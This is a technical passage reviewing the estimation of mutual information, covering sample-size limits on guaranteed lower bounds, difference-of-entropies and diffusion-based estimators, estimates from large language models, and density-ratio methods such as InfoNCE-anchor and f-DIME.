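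Certifying mutual information takes many sample pairs when the variables can take many values. The basic method would need about 640 million pairs to certify the 10 bits in the 1,024-symbol copying example to within 1 nat.

### What becomes possible without each condition

The theorem applies to estimates that are distribution-free, hold with high confidence and are lower bounds. Dropping any one of these properties removes the limit, but the drawback depends on which one is dropped.

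The decoy distributions are a problem only for rules that must be valid on them, as a distribution-free bound must be. Suppose a researcher knows that the data come from the 128-pair Gaussian problem, with the same unknown correlation in every pair. Estimating that correlation separately for each of the 128 coordinates from 10,000 samples gives the mutual information with a standard error of about 0.1 nats, even when the true value is 106 nats. A distribution-free bound could certify at most 23.4 nats from the same data. The researcher's rule may be wrong on the decoy list of pairs, but this does no harm because that list is not Gaussian.

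When one marginal distribution is known, the Barber–Agakov bound is an ordinary average that a researcher can often estimate without an exponential number of samples, provided that the individual terms do not vary too much. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, point to two settings where knowing a marginal is realistic. In simulation-based inference, scientists choose the distribution of a simulator's parameters. In a deep generative model, the designer fixes the distribution of the latent variables, the random numbers from which the model makes an image. If the conditional density of the image given those variables is also known, the paper's method gives tight upper and lower bounds even when the mutual information is large. It moves from an easy distribution to the one of interest through many intermediate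 steps, so that no single step depends on extremely rare samples.

For continuous variables, a smoothness assumption can replace knowledge of a density. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) derives confidence bounds for differential entropy, and in principle for mutual information, from a known limit on how steeply the density changes and a known bounded region that contains all the data. Both assumptions are necessary. The limit on steepness rules out the tiny clouds used in the resampling argument.

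Knowing that the symbols come from a finite set helps less. Estimating entropy accurately for every distribution over d symbols takes a number of samples proportional to d/ln d, as *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (2014) and *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (2026) report. N samples are therefore enough for roughly N ln N symbols, whose maximum entropy is only slightly above ln N.

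**High confidence.** The NWJ estimate with a fixed critic is a lower bound only on average. That average can be as large as the mutual information itself, but the estimate then has the exponential variance described in the previous section. Lowering the confidence level moderately gains little, because the resampling argument still caps all but a fraction δ + 1/(2k) of the rule's values at 2 ln N + ln k. With δ at 10%, the rule can return anything on one sample in ten, but the cap on the other samples barely changes.

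No finite upper bound on mutual information can have the same guarantee for every distribution. Suppose that once in a billion draws, X and Y are both copies of the same random string of 10¹² bits. This adds about 1,000 bits to the mutual information, but a sample of a million pairs will almost certainly contain no such draw. The sample therefore cannot rule out this case or much more extreme ones. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes the same asymmetry between lower and upper bounds for other quantities. For example, data can show with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but they cannot rule out further peaks that are too small to see.

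The remaining option is an estimate that is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It can be large and close to the truth, but its accuracy cannot be certified from the sample. Foresti and colleagues tested a diffusion-based estimator on 64-dimensional data with a true value of 128 nats. It recovered about 100 nats for Gaussian data and 50, 82 and 72 nats for three other distributions. Certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ pairs.

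### Common misreadings

Many papers cite the theorem in a stronger form than McAllester and Stratos proved. Foresti and colleagues quote it correctly but then add that any estimate that makes no assumptions about the distribution is at most ln N. This is true of one method, which treats the observed sample as the whole distribution and computes its mutual information, because N pairs have an entropy of at most ln N. Other methods can exceed ln N. In the previous section's copying example, the DV formula returned 100 nats from 64 pairs. That estimate was badly wrong, but the Gaussian example shows that an estimate above ln N can also be right.

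No estimator can be reliably accurate for every distribution when mutual information is well above 2 ln N. If one were always within 1 nat of the truth with probability 0.99, subtracting 1 from its value would give a guaranteed lower bound, and the theorem would apply to it. An estimator may still be accurate on the data at hand, but evidence for its accuracy has to come from outside the sample, such as knowledge of the data or tests on similar problems with known answers.

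*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the KL theorem for two fixed distributions but omits the requirement that the bound be valid for every other pair of distributions, which makes the statement false. If the true divergence is 10 nats, a rule that always returns 10 is never too high for that pair, yet with 100 samples it is more than twice ln N. The rule fails the original condition because it is too high for every pair with a smaller divergence.

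They also conclude that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs e^I samples. Brekelmans and colleagues give the same requirement for accurate estimation in general, although elsewhere in the paper they make the narrower claim about lower bounds. For mutual information, the theorem implies only that N must be at least about e^((I − 5)/2). At 20 nats, this is 1,808 pairs, while e^I is 485 million. InfoNCE and NWJ need the larger number, but in favourable cases other bounds can need far fewer pairs. For example, the matching rule for exact copies can certify 20 nats from about 280,000 pairs. At 100 nats the difference no longer matters in practice, because even the smaller requirement is about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs.

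N in the theorem counts all the pairs a rule uses, which may come from more than one batch. McAllester and Stratos list ln 128, or 4.85 nats, beside their Gaussian results, which is the InfoNCE ceiling for their batches of 128 pairs. A rule that used all 384,000 pairs from the training run could return up to 30.7 nats under the theorem, so a value above 4.85 does not by itself show that a lower bound has failed.

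## Measuring mutual information as a difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos's theorem limits guaranteed lower bounds, so an estimate without a guarantee can be larger. McAllester and Stratos proposed one, the difference-of-entropies estimator (DoE). The estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit a model q(x) to samples of X by minimising the average of −ln q(x).
2. Fit a model q(x|y) to true pairs by minimising the average of −ln q(x|y).
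3. Subtract the second average from the first.

If X is a sentence and Y its translation, the first model is an ordinary language model and the second is a translation model. The estimate is the reduction, in nats, in the loss for predicting the sentence when the translation is given. The method needs no critic, negative samples or partition function.

The averages in step 3 must use pairs that the models did not train on, because models that have memorised N different pairs can give an estimate of ln N whatever the true mutual information is. McAllester and Stratos used validation data to choose their text models and separate test pairs to compute their text estimates.

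### Why a cross-entropy is easy to measure

The cross-entropy of a fixed model is an ordinary average. Suppose that the loss −ln q(x) always lies between 0 and F. McAllester and Stratos apply a standard result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss over N fresh samples is within

F · √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the model's true cross-entropy. The error shrinks as 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it, even if the cross-entropy is thousands of nats. The upper limit F is easy to arrange for text. Mixing a little of a uniform distribution into the model ensures that no text has a probability below e^(−F).

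The guarantee is still loose. Under a uniform model, a news article of at most 400 words from a vocabulary of 100,001 has a loss of at most about 4,600 nats. With 68,348 fresh articles, the formula gives a 95% margin of about 24 nats for each of the two terms. The real sampling error is probably much smaller, because most losses are far below the worst case. Long articles also have high losses under both models, and these losses largely cancel in the subtraction.

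A guaranteed lower bound on entropy is much harder to obtain than an upper bound because it implies that no possible model can achieve a cross-entropy below it. A measured cross-entropy is only an upper bound, so the true entropy could be much smaller even when the measured value is large.

### The error formula

The cross-entropy of a model is the true entropy plus the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model. Applying this to both terms and subtracting gives

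expected DoE = I(X;Y) + KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)) − average over y of KL(p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y))

The error is therefore the marginal model's divergence from the truth minus the conditional model's. If the marginal model's divergence is 3 nats and the conditional model's is 1, the estimate is 2 nats too high. If these values are swapped, it is 2 nats too low. If the two divergences are equal, the estimate is exact, even when both models are poor.

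In the weather example, the true mutual information is 0.193 nats. Suppose that the marginal model gives rain a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the conditional model gives the forecast a 90% chance of being correct instead of 80%. The cross-entropies are 0.714 and 0.545 nats, so DoE gives 0.169, which is too low. If the marginal model is even less accurate and gives rain a probability of 0.7, its cross-entropy rises to 0.780 and DoE gives 0.236, which is too high.

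DoE is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on mutual information, as McAllester and Stratos state. Unlike with valid lower bounds, a larger DoE estimate is not necessarily more accurate, because a better conditional model raises the estimate and a better marginal model lowers it. Researchers can still compare models on each cross-entropy separately, since a lower cross-entropy always means a smaller divergence from the true distribution.

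### Is the estimator "more statistically justified"?

McAllester and Stratos conclude that the difference of entropies is "a more statistically justified approach than maximizing a lower bound". The comparison is convincing for the Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ bounds, because they require the average of an exponential, which rare pairs dominate, while the difference of entropies needs only averages of logarithms.

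The comparison with InfoNCE is less clear. The InfoNCE loss is also a cross-entropy whose average is easy to measure, but the bound it gives cannot exceed ln K. The resulting error has a known direction, and for the best critic it shrinks as K grows. DoE has no ceiling, but its error can have either sign, and more test data do not reduce it. The 1/√N result concerns only the distance between a measured loss and the model's true cross-entropy, not the distance between that cross-entropy and the entropy.

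An extreme case shows how large that second distance can be. Let Y be a random 128-bit key and X a 10,000-bit string that a secure cipher generates from it. The mutual information is at most 128 bits, the entropy of the key. No feasible model can predict X without the key, so the lowest marginal cross-entropy anyone can reach is about 10,000 bits. A conditional model that runs the cipher has a loss of zero. DoE therefore estimates the mutual information at about 10,000 bits, and collecting more strings would not reveal the mistake.

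A good language model may come close to the true entropy of news articles, unlike that of ciphertext. But we cannot verify this from any sample, so it remains an assumption about the models. DoE replaces a sampling problem with a modelling problem, which is worthwhile when accurate models are available.

### When the entropy of X is known

If H(X) is known, a marginal model is not needed. Subtracting the conditional cross-entropy from H(X) gives the Barber–Agakov bound, which never exceeds the true mutual information. When the cross-entropy is estimated from samples, also subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a high-confidence lower bound, which can be large.

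For example, let X be 100 fair random bits and Y a copy in which each bit has a 10% chance of being wrong. The entropy of X is 69.3 nats and the true mutual information is 36.8 nats. A conditional model with the right error rate has a cross-entropy of 32.5 nats, and its loss on a single pair can vary by up to 220 nats. With 10,000 pairs and 99% confidence, the sampling margin is 3.3 nats, so one can certify that the mutual information is at least about 33.5 nats. McAllester and Stratos's theorem gives a limit of 23.4 nats for 10,000 pairs.

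The two results are consistent because the theorem covers only rules that are valid for every distribution, and this rule is valid only when H(X) is 69.3 nats. The decoy in the previous section's resampling argument is limited to a list of 17N² pairs, here 1.7 billion, so H(X) under the decoy is at most 21.3 nats. The rule would wrongly return about 33.5 on most samples from the decoy, but its guarantee doesn't apply to a distribution with such low entropy.

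The value of H(X) therefore has to come from outside the sample. The data cannot guarantee that H(X) is large, because the theorem's proof limits the lower bounds on entropy that a sample can guarantee. If the assumed value is 20 nats too high, the bound rises by 20 nats and may no longer be valid.

One can estimate the entropy of a variable with few possible values by counting, but its mutual information with any other variable is then small too. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, needed a reference value for the mutual information between a DNA sequence and its label, human or worm. They calculated H(Y) from the label frequencies and approximated H(Y|X) by the entropy of a yes-or-no variable whose probability is a classifier's accuracy. This is exact if the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every sequence. Otherwise, by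 Fano's inequality, the difference between the two entropies is still a lower bound on the mutual information. With two equally common labels and 90% accuracy, the difference is 0.368 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

Large known entropies usually come from experiments in which someone chooses the input at random. Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026), in *ML-PWS*, use this to turn DoE into a lower bound for time series. Y is an input signal with a known distribution, and X is the response that the experimenter records. They fit a neural network for q(x|y), as in DoE, but calculate the marginal from it instead of training a second network:

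q(x) = average of q(x|y) over the known distribution of y

The marginal model's divergence from the truth then cannot exceed the conditional model's, because the conditional divergence measures how well one could tell real pairs from model pairs, and removing y cannot make them easier to tell apart. The difference of cross-entropies is therefore at most I(X;Y). This difference is also the known-entropy bound with the variables exchanged, because Bayes' rule turns q(x|y) and the input distribution into a model of the input given the response.

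The guarantee assumes an exact average over inputs, but Reinhardt and colleagues estimate that average from simulated inputs. With too few of them, ln q(x) is too low on average and the mutual information comes out too high. The same effect inflates sampled Donsker–Varadhan values. However, the number of simulated inputs is limited by computing time, not by the number of recordings. The method also concentrates the simulation on inputs that could have produced the recorded response, and extrapolates to an infinite number of simulated inputs.

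Reinhardt and colleagues compared ML-PWS with DoE on simulated systems with known answers. In one, the response was a strongly nonlinear function of the signal, and its next value was normally distributed given the signal but not otherwise. DoE's Gaussian model therefore suited the conditional distribution but not the marginal, and DoE overestimated the mutual information. In another system, the signal affected only the variance of the response. ML-PWS was too low with little data and reached the true value with about 1,000 training examples, while DoE levelled off above it. When Reinhardt and colleagues deliberately gave both methods a model that ignored correlations between two outputs, ML-PWS still gave a valid lower bound, but DoE became worse. A more flexible marginal model would presumably have reduced DoE's error, but a user with real data would not know how flexible it had to be.

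### The Gaussian experiment

McAllester and Stratos compared DoE with six lower-bound estimators on the 128-dimensional Gaussian problem from the first section. They used batches of 128 pairs, so the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 4.85 nats.

| Method | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
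| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| NWJ with a classifier as critic | 1.50 | 5.55 | 13.41 |
| InfoNCE (CPC) | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Interpolated (InfoNCE and NWJ) | 2.77 | 8.18 | 10.45 |
| DoE, Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| DoE, logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

DoE was the most accurate estimator in every column and the only one to come close to the two larger values. McAllester and Stratos add that the Donsker–Varadhan, MINE and NWJ estimates were highly unstable, so the table makes them look more reliable than they were.

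McAllester and Stratos tuned the settings of every method, such as the learning rate and network size, to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value. This limits what the experiment shows about real data, where the true value is unknown. For DoE, one could realistically choose the settings with the lowest cross-entropy on fresh data instead, but the table does not show how well that would have worked.

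The choice of models also helped DoE. The Gaussian version used the family of distributions that had generated the data, so it only had to find the right parameters. The logistic version used the wrong family but did equally well because its errors cancelled. Shifting and rescaling two distributions together leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged, so a logistic distribution with free centre and width fits every normal distribution equally badly. The divergence is about 0.0095 nats per coordinate, or 1.2 nats over 128 coordinates. X is normal both with and without knowledge of Y, so both cross-entropies are too high by the same 1.2 nats, and the subtraction removes the error. With most wrong models the errors would not cancel exactly, so this result is not good evidence that DoE tolerates wrong models in general.

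Later tests with other distributions found large errors. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* reports that the original DoE did well on Gaussian data but had a large bias when one variable was cubed. *MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023) included DoE in a benchmark of 40 problems with true values up to 1.7 nats. On two problems with long-tailed Student distributions and true values of 0.2 and 0.4 nats, the Gaussian version of DoE returned 6.7 and 7.9, while InfoNCE returned 0.2 and 0.3. A Gaussian model gives extreme values far too little probability, and the overestimate implies that this raised the marginal entropy estimate more than the conditional one. When mutual information is this small, the ln K ceiling hardly matters and InfoNCE is the safer choice.

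### News articles and translations

McAllester and Stratos also applied DoE to text, where the true mutual information is unknown. One dataset contained pairs of related news articles. Its creators had used the first sentence of one article as a search query and picked a second article published within two weeks of the first. The other dataset contained pairs of English and German sentences that were translations of each other. McAllester and Stratos used a recurrent neural network as the language model and a similar network that could also read the partner text as the conditional model.

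| Pairs | Loss without partner (nats) | Loss with partner (nats) | Estimate (nats) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related articles | 1,131.74 | 1,048.33 | 83.41 | 120.34 |
| Translations | 81.73 | 43.80 | 37.93 | 54.72 |
| Shuffled articles | – | – | – | −2.38 |
| Shuffled translations | – | – | – | −2.64 |

The article and translation estimates both exceed the theorem's limit for guaranteed lower bounds, which is about 42 bits for this dataset. Both are plausible, since a translation should determine much of a sentence and a related article shares some names and events with it.

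The accuracy of these estimates is uncertain, particularly for the articles. The estimate of 83 nats is the difference between two losses of more than 1,000 nats, so it is only about 7% of the larger one. If the language model's loss were 2% further above the true entropy than the conditional model's loss is above the true conditional entropy, the estimate would be about 23 nats too high. A better network would lower both losses, but nobody can predict which would fall more. The translation estimate is 46% of the larger of its two losses, so the same relative error would matter much less.

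The shuffled pairs have zero true mutual information, so their negative estimate means that the conditional model did slightly worse than the language model, by about 2.5 bits. This shows that the estimator doesn't give a positive value when there is no dependence. But the test is easy, because when the partner text is useless, both models have the same task and make nearly the same errors. With related pairs, the conditional model has to learn something that the language model does not, so their errors may differ.

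### Making the two models share their errors

According to the error formula, making the two divergences more alike could improve DoE even without better models. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* does this by using a single network for both models. The network is a normalizing flow, which reversibly transforms the data into a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, so that one can calculate the density of the original data. One part of the network processes x, and a set of connections feeds in y. The network models X given Y when these connections are on and X alone when they are set to zero. Training alternates between the two.

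On Gaussian data with 20 to 100 dimensions, this estimator avoided the underestimates of the critic-based methods. On cubed data, its estimates were too low by an amount that grew with the true value, but the error was much smaller than for the other methods. Comparing it with two separate flows of the same type tests the effect of sharing more directly. The separate flows were slightly biased with small samples and more biased on cubed data with little mutual information. The shared network had neither bias. But when only a few of the coordinates were correlated, the separate flows did better at high mutual information. Sharing a network therefore helps in some cases, but the error formula does not ensure that the two divergences will be equal.

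Diffusion models can also estimate mutual information. Their predictions give the score at each noise level, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. Franzese and colleagues express the KL divergence between two distributions as a weighted sum, over all noise levels, of the squared difference between their scores. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of p(x|y) from p(x), so their estimator, MINDE, compares the scores that a single network produces with and without y. Another variant estimates the entropy of each distribution by comparing it with a Gaussian, then takes the difference between the two entropies.

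If the network makes the same error with and without y, the error cancels, as a fault in a scale cancels when one weighs a container full and then empty. MINDE is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so the theorem does not limit it, but it has no guarantee of accuracy. Its best variant was within 0.1 nats of the truth on 35 of the 40 benchmark problems, compared with 24 for MINE. It also passed Song and Ermon's self-consistency tests.

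*MMG* measures the same quantity through the denoising error itself. If one adds noise to x and asks the best possible denoiser to recover it, knowing y can only reduce the average squared error. Let γ be the signal-to-noise ratio. Then

I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [ error without y − error with y ] dγ

where the integral runs over all γ from 0 to infinity. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the errors are 1/(1 + γ) and (1 − ρ²)/(1 + γ(1 − ρ²)), and half the area between the two curves is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), the value from the first section. A trained denoiser is not the best possible one, so both curves are too high in practice and the estimate again depends on how far the two excesses cancel.

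These methods add noise to continuous numbers, which does not suit text or DNA. Foresti and colleagues adapted the approach to discrete data with INFO-SEDD, in which the noise replaces symbols with a blank. When all of Y is blanked out, the network models X alone, so one network trained on pairs provides both the joint and the marginal distributions. With 100,000 training samples and a true value of 50 nats, INFO-SEDD estimated 47.77 nats. MINDE, which had to treat the symbols as continuous vectors, estimated 32.60, SMILE 18.97 and MINE 7.21.

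Foresti and colleagues built a test for real text that does not require knowing the true mutual information. They paired each computer-written summary with its own source article with probability ρ and with a random article otherwise. If the correct pairs have a large mutual information I, the mixture's mutual information is about ρI minus the entropy of the choice between the correct and a random article, which is at most ln 2. The estimates should therefore rise almost in a straight line as ρ goes from 0 to 1. INFO-SEDD followed this pattern more closely than the other methods. The test would not detect an estimator that was wrong by a constant factor.

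### Estimates from large language models

Large language models already assign probabilities to text, so one can calculate both terms of DoE without training anything. In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used Meta's 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 to estimate the mutual information between the first and second halves of passages from old books and Wikipedia. They subtracted the model's loss on the second half given the first from its loss on the second half alone. They derive the same error formula as above and note that the estimator "no longer provides a bound".

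The loss on the second half alone, the marginal loss, was the difficult term. Language models are trained to predict text from the beginning of a document, so they treat the second half of a passage as an opening even though it may start in the middle of a sentence. They therefore give its first few words too little probability, which makes the marginal loss too high and inflates the estimate of mutual information. Chen and colleagues found that most of the error came from the first two tokens (words or parts of words), and they corrected for this error with simple frequency counts.

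They also tried an estimator that avoids the marginal term by subtracting the average of ln q(y|x) over shuffled pairs from its average over true pairs. With a perfect model, this gives an upper bound on mutual information, because the average of ln p(y|x) over unrelated first halves is at most ln p(y). With both estimators, the estimated mutual information grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens. Both use the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Chen and colleagues think that both probably underestimate the exponent.

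*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes a way to reduce the divergence in an entropy estimate by measuring the cross-entropy of language models of different sizes on the same text. The text should be newer than the models, so that none of them has trained on it. The curve k·m^(−α) + h, where m is model size, is then fitted to the results, and h is taken as the entropy. This assumes that the divergence vanishes as models grow. On the ciphertext from the earlier example, every model would have a loss of about 10,000 bits, so the curve would be flat and h would be about 10,000 bits instead of 128.

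A user who can only send prompts to a model can instead ask it for the probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) does this to estimate pointwise mutual information, ln p(y|x) − ln p(y), the value for a single pair. One of its datasets records the first word people say in response to another word. Of those who heard "shove", 94% said "push", while "push" made up 0.05% of all responses, so the pointwise value is 7.54 nats. To estimate the conditional probability, the prompt gave the model a list of candidate words plus the option "other", since a closed list would force it to divide all the probability among the words shown. This prompt gave the best conditional estimates on all three of the paper's datasets.

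Estimating the marginal was the main obstacle on two of the three. A language model may accurately estimate how common "push" is in English, but the calculation requires its frequency among the responses in this experiment. If the model gives 0.5% instead of 0.05%, the estimate for the pair falls by 2.3 nats, however accurate the conditional probability is. Woodrow and Piech therefore showed the model four example pairs and some of the possible responses from the dataset before asking for the marginal. Their best methods produced rankings of pairs that had a correlation of up to 0.78 with the ranking from human data.

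## Density-ratio estimates that are not lower bounds

The difference of entropies avoids the limit on guaranteed bounds by modelling X twice, with and without Y, but a classifier can avoid it without modelling X. A plug-in estimator trains a classifier to tell true pairs from independent ones, computes the density ratio from the classifier's probabilities, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over fresh true pairs. In the weather example, a classifier that has learned the ratios 1.6 and 0.4 gives 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats, the correct value.

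### What the plug-in estimate assumes

Let exp f(x,y) be the learned density ratio and Z its average over independent pairs. For the true ratio, Z = 1. The plug-in estimate is the average of f over true pairs. The Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound subtracts ln Z from this average, so the plug-in estimate is the DV bound with Z assumed to be 1. If Z is larger than 1, the estimate can exceed the mutual information by up to ln Z.

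Leaving out the partition function removes most of the variance when the estimated ratio is accurate. In the 1,024-symbol copying example, every true pair has a ratio of 1,024, so the plug-in estimate with a perfect critic is always 6.93 nats. The NWJ estimate, also with a perfect critic, was off by at least 1 nat on every sample of 64. In the 20-dimensional Gaussian problem at 10 nats, the plug-in estimate from 1,024 true pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.11 nats, compared with about 690 for NWJ.

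Even with a perfect ratio, some variance can remain because, as Foresti and colleagues point out, the log ratio itself varies widely between pairs for some distributions. For example, if X and Y are both blank 99% of the time and otherwise share one of 10¹² equally likely values, the mutual information is 0.33 nats, and almost all of it comes from the rare 1%. The average log ratio over 1,000 true pairs then has a standard deviation of about 0.10 nats.

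Learning the ratio is harder. Suppose a classifier for the copying example sees only whether x and y match, and trains on 64 true pairs and 64 independent ones. With probability 94%, no independent pair matches, so training pushes the score for a match towards infinity and the plug-in estimate rises with it. Pairing each x with the y from every other true pair helps, because about four of these 4,032 combinations match on average, which puts the estimated ratio near 1,024. When matches are much rarer, reshuffling the pairs produces none, and the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates.

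Plain InfoNCE cannot supply the density ratio because its critic learns the ratio only up to an arbitrary factor c(y). Multiplying every exponentiated score by ten leaves the loss unchanged but raises the plug-in estimate by ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

### Adding a class with no positive

Ryu and colleagues remove this ambiguity with InfoNCE-anchor. As before, the classifier receives an item y and K candidates and predicts which position holds the true partner. InfoNCE-anchor adds class 0, the "anchor", for the case where no position does because all K candidates are independent draws from p(x). Each position has prior probability 1/(K + ν) and the anchor has ν/(K + ν), where ν is a positive number the user chooses.

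Under the anchor, the probability of drawing a particular set of candidates is p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(x_K). If position i holds the partner, it is r(xᵢ,y) times as large. Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(position i) = r(xᵢ,y) / (ν + Σⱼ r(xⱼ,y))

P(anchor) = ν / (ν + Σⱼ r(xⱼ,y))

The classifier has the same form, with the learned ratio g = exp f in place of r. The loss is its cross-entropy:

−K/(K + ν) · average of ln [ g(x₁,y) / (ν + Σⱼ g(xⱼ,y)) ] − ν/(K + ν) · average of ln [ ν / (ν + Σⱼ g(xⱼ,y)) ]

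The first average is over candidate sets with the partner in position 1, and the second is over sets without a partner.

The odds of position i against the anchor are r(xᵢ,y)/ν, so they depend on the size of the ratio. In the "bread" example, the ratios are 3, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. With ν = 1, the ratios and ν add up to 6, so "butter" has probability 3/6 = 0.5 and the anchor has 1/6. If the critic's estimates of all four ratios are ten times too large, the anchor's probability falls to 1/51 and the average loss rises from 1.358 to 1.579 nats. If they are ten times too small, the loss rises to 1.891 nats. Plain InfoNCE has the same loss in all three cases. Because every item y uses the same anchor, the scores for "bread" and "guitar" share a common scale.

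Ryu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a critic flexible enough to represent the true ratio, only that ratio minimizes the loss. This flexibility matters more than it did for InfoNCE, because the anchor requires the critic to put all items on one scale. Ma and Collins found that the binary objective, which has the same requirement, can get the odds between candidates wrong when a model with few parameters cannot meet it.

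Both older objectives are special cases:

- If ν is 0 and K is at least 2, the anchor disappears and the loss is InfoNCE.
- If K is 1, the classifier decides whether a single candidate is the true partner, with probability r/(ν + r). This is noise-contrastive estimation with ν noise samples per data sample.

Ryu and colleagues show that, for very large K, the loss behaves like the DV bound if ν/K shrinks to zero and like the NWJ bound if ν/K grows without limit, with a continuous range of bounds in between. Unlike the DV and NWJ estimators, InfoNCE-anchor uses the bound only for training.

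The method needs no extra data, because in a batch of 64 pairs the 63 partners of the other items already form a set without a partner for y. Ryu and colleagues use K = 63 and ν = 1 for this batch size, so the anchor term has a weight of only 1/64.

### How InfoNCE-anchor performed

Ryu and colleagues used a benchmark from *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024). It pairs images, or film reviews, by class, as in the first section's same-class test. With two equally common classes, each pair shares exactly 1 bit. Joining ten such images into one gives 10 bits. To reach lower values, Lee and Rhee change the class of Y with a fixed probability. For example, changing each of ten classes 24% of the time leaves about 2 bits in total.

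The tests covered Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits and BERT embeddings of reviews, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. The batch size was 64, so InfoNCE could not exceed 6 bits. Over 20 runs, InfoNCE-anchor followed the true value most closely on all three kinds of data. The version with K = 1 did about as well on Gaussian data but worse on images and text, so the larger candidate set seems to help in learning the density ratio.

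The benchmark suits this kind of method. At 10 bits, the image problem is equivalent to the copying example, because the density ratio is 1,024 if all ten classes agree and 0 otherwise. A critic that recognises the classes therefore only has to learn one more number.

For the protein-interaction task from the second section, Ryu and colleagues estimated the density ratios from the representations of a protein language model. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one (0.5 is chance). LMI is an earlier method that compresses each variable before estimating.

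| Protein pairs | LMI | Binary classifier (K = 1, ν = 1) | InfoNCE-anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinases and their targets | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
| Ligands and their receptors | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |

The kinase differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the ligand result is clearer. The test is also weak evidence about the accuracy of mutual-information estimates, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and would be the same if every ratio were ten times too large.

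### f-DIME and the choice of loss

Many other losses also have the density ratio as their solution. Letizia, Novello and Tonello (2023), in *Mutual Information Estimation via f-Divergence and Data Derangements*, built a family of plug-in estimators, f-DIME, from f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of φ(r) over independent pairs, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(r) = r ln r gives the KL divergence. To estimate one, they train a network T to maximise

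average of T over true pairs − average of φ*(T) over independent pairs

where φ*(t) is the largest value of tr − φ(r) over all r. The best T is φ′(r), the derivative of φ at the density ratio. Inverting this function recovers r, and the average of ln r over true pairs is the estimate. For the KL divergence, T is ln r + 1 and the training objective is the NWJ bound, but f-DIME reports the average of T − 1 and ignores the partition function.

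Letizia and colleagues prove that f-DIME has lower variance than MINE and NWJ, assuming each already has the optimal network. The proof therefore does not cover how well training finds the density ratio.

Ryu and colleagues show that f-DIME corresponds to their own method with K = 1 and ν = 1. Their general version allows any strictly proper scoring rule, a loss that only the true probabilities minimise. In theory all these rules lead to the same ratio, but in their experiments ordinary cross-entropy did best and another rule, the spherical score, was clearly worse.

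Letizia and colleagues also found a problem with shuffling partners within a batch to make independent pairs. In a batch of N pairs, a shuffle leaves one item, on average, with its own partner. The "independent" pairs are then a mixture that contains a fraction 1/N of true pairs, and the ratio of true pairs to this mixture cannot exceed N. The classifier therefore learns the wrong ratio, and the estimate cannot exceed ln N, which is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64. McAllester and Stratos used the same mixture as a decoy in their proof for KL divergence. Letizia and colleagues remove the ln N ceiling by using derangements, which are shuffles that leave no item in its original place.

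### Splitting one large estimate into smaller ones

Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, raised the InfoNCE ceiling without giving up the lower bound. Their method, DEMI, uses the chain rule. If x′ is a part of x, such as an image with some pixels hidden, then

I(x;y) = I(x′;y) + I(x;y|x′)

The last term is the information that the rest of x adds once x′ is known. Each term has its own InfoNCE bound, which can reach ln K, so the sum can reach 2 ln K. Splitting x into more parts raises this maximum further.

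In the copying example, let x′ be the first five of the symbol's ten bits. With 64 candidates, the best InfoNCE value for each half is 4.60 bits, for a total of 9.20 bits, compared with 5.94 bits without the split. But the negatives for the second half must share their first five bits with the positive. Only one symbol in 32 does, so finding 63 of them takes about 2,000 random draws. In general, these negatives must come from p(y|x′), which is usually unknown.

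Sordoni and colleagues tested DEMI on Gaussian data with true values from 5 to 20 nats. When they could sample from the true p(y|x′), DEMI captured more information than InfoNCE with a tenth as many candidates. They also proposed ways to do without these samples, such as giving more weight to ordinary negatives that fit x′, but training the critic on such a weighted loss gave high-variance results. DEMI is of historical interest here because it is still a sum of lower bounds, and any version with a distribution-free guarantee would fall under McAllester and Stratos's theorem.

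Foresti and colleagues describe a related idea, "telescoping" estimators, which instead split the density ratio by placing a chain of intermediate distributions between the true pairs and the independent ones. A classifier estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions, and the log ratios add up to the full log ratio. Each step is easy because neighbouring distributions overlap, so no single classifier has to learn a ratio of 10⁴⁶. The result is a plug-in estimate, not a bound. The drawbacks are extra computation and the need to design a suitable chain.

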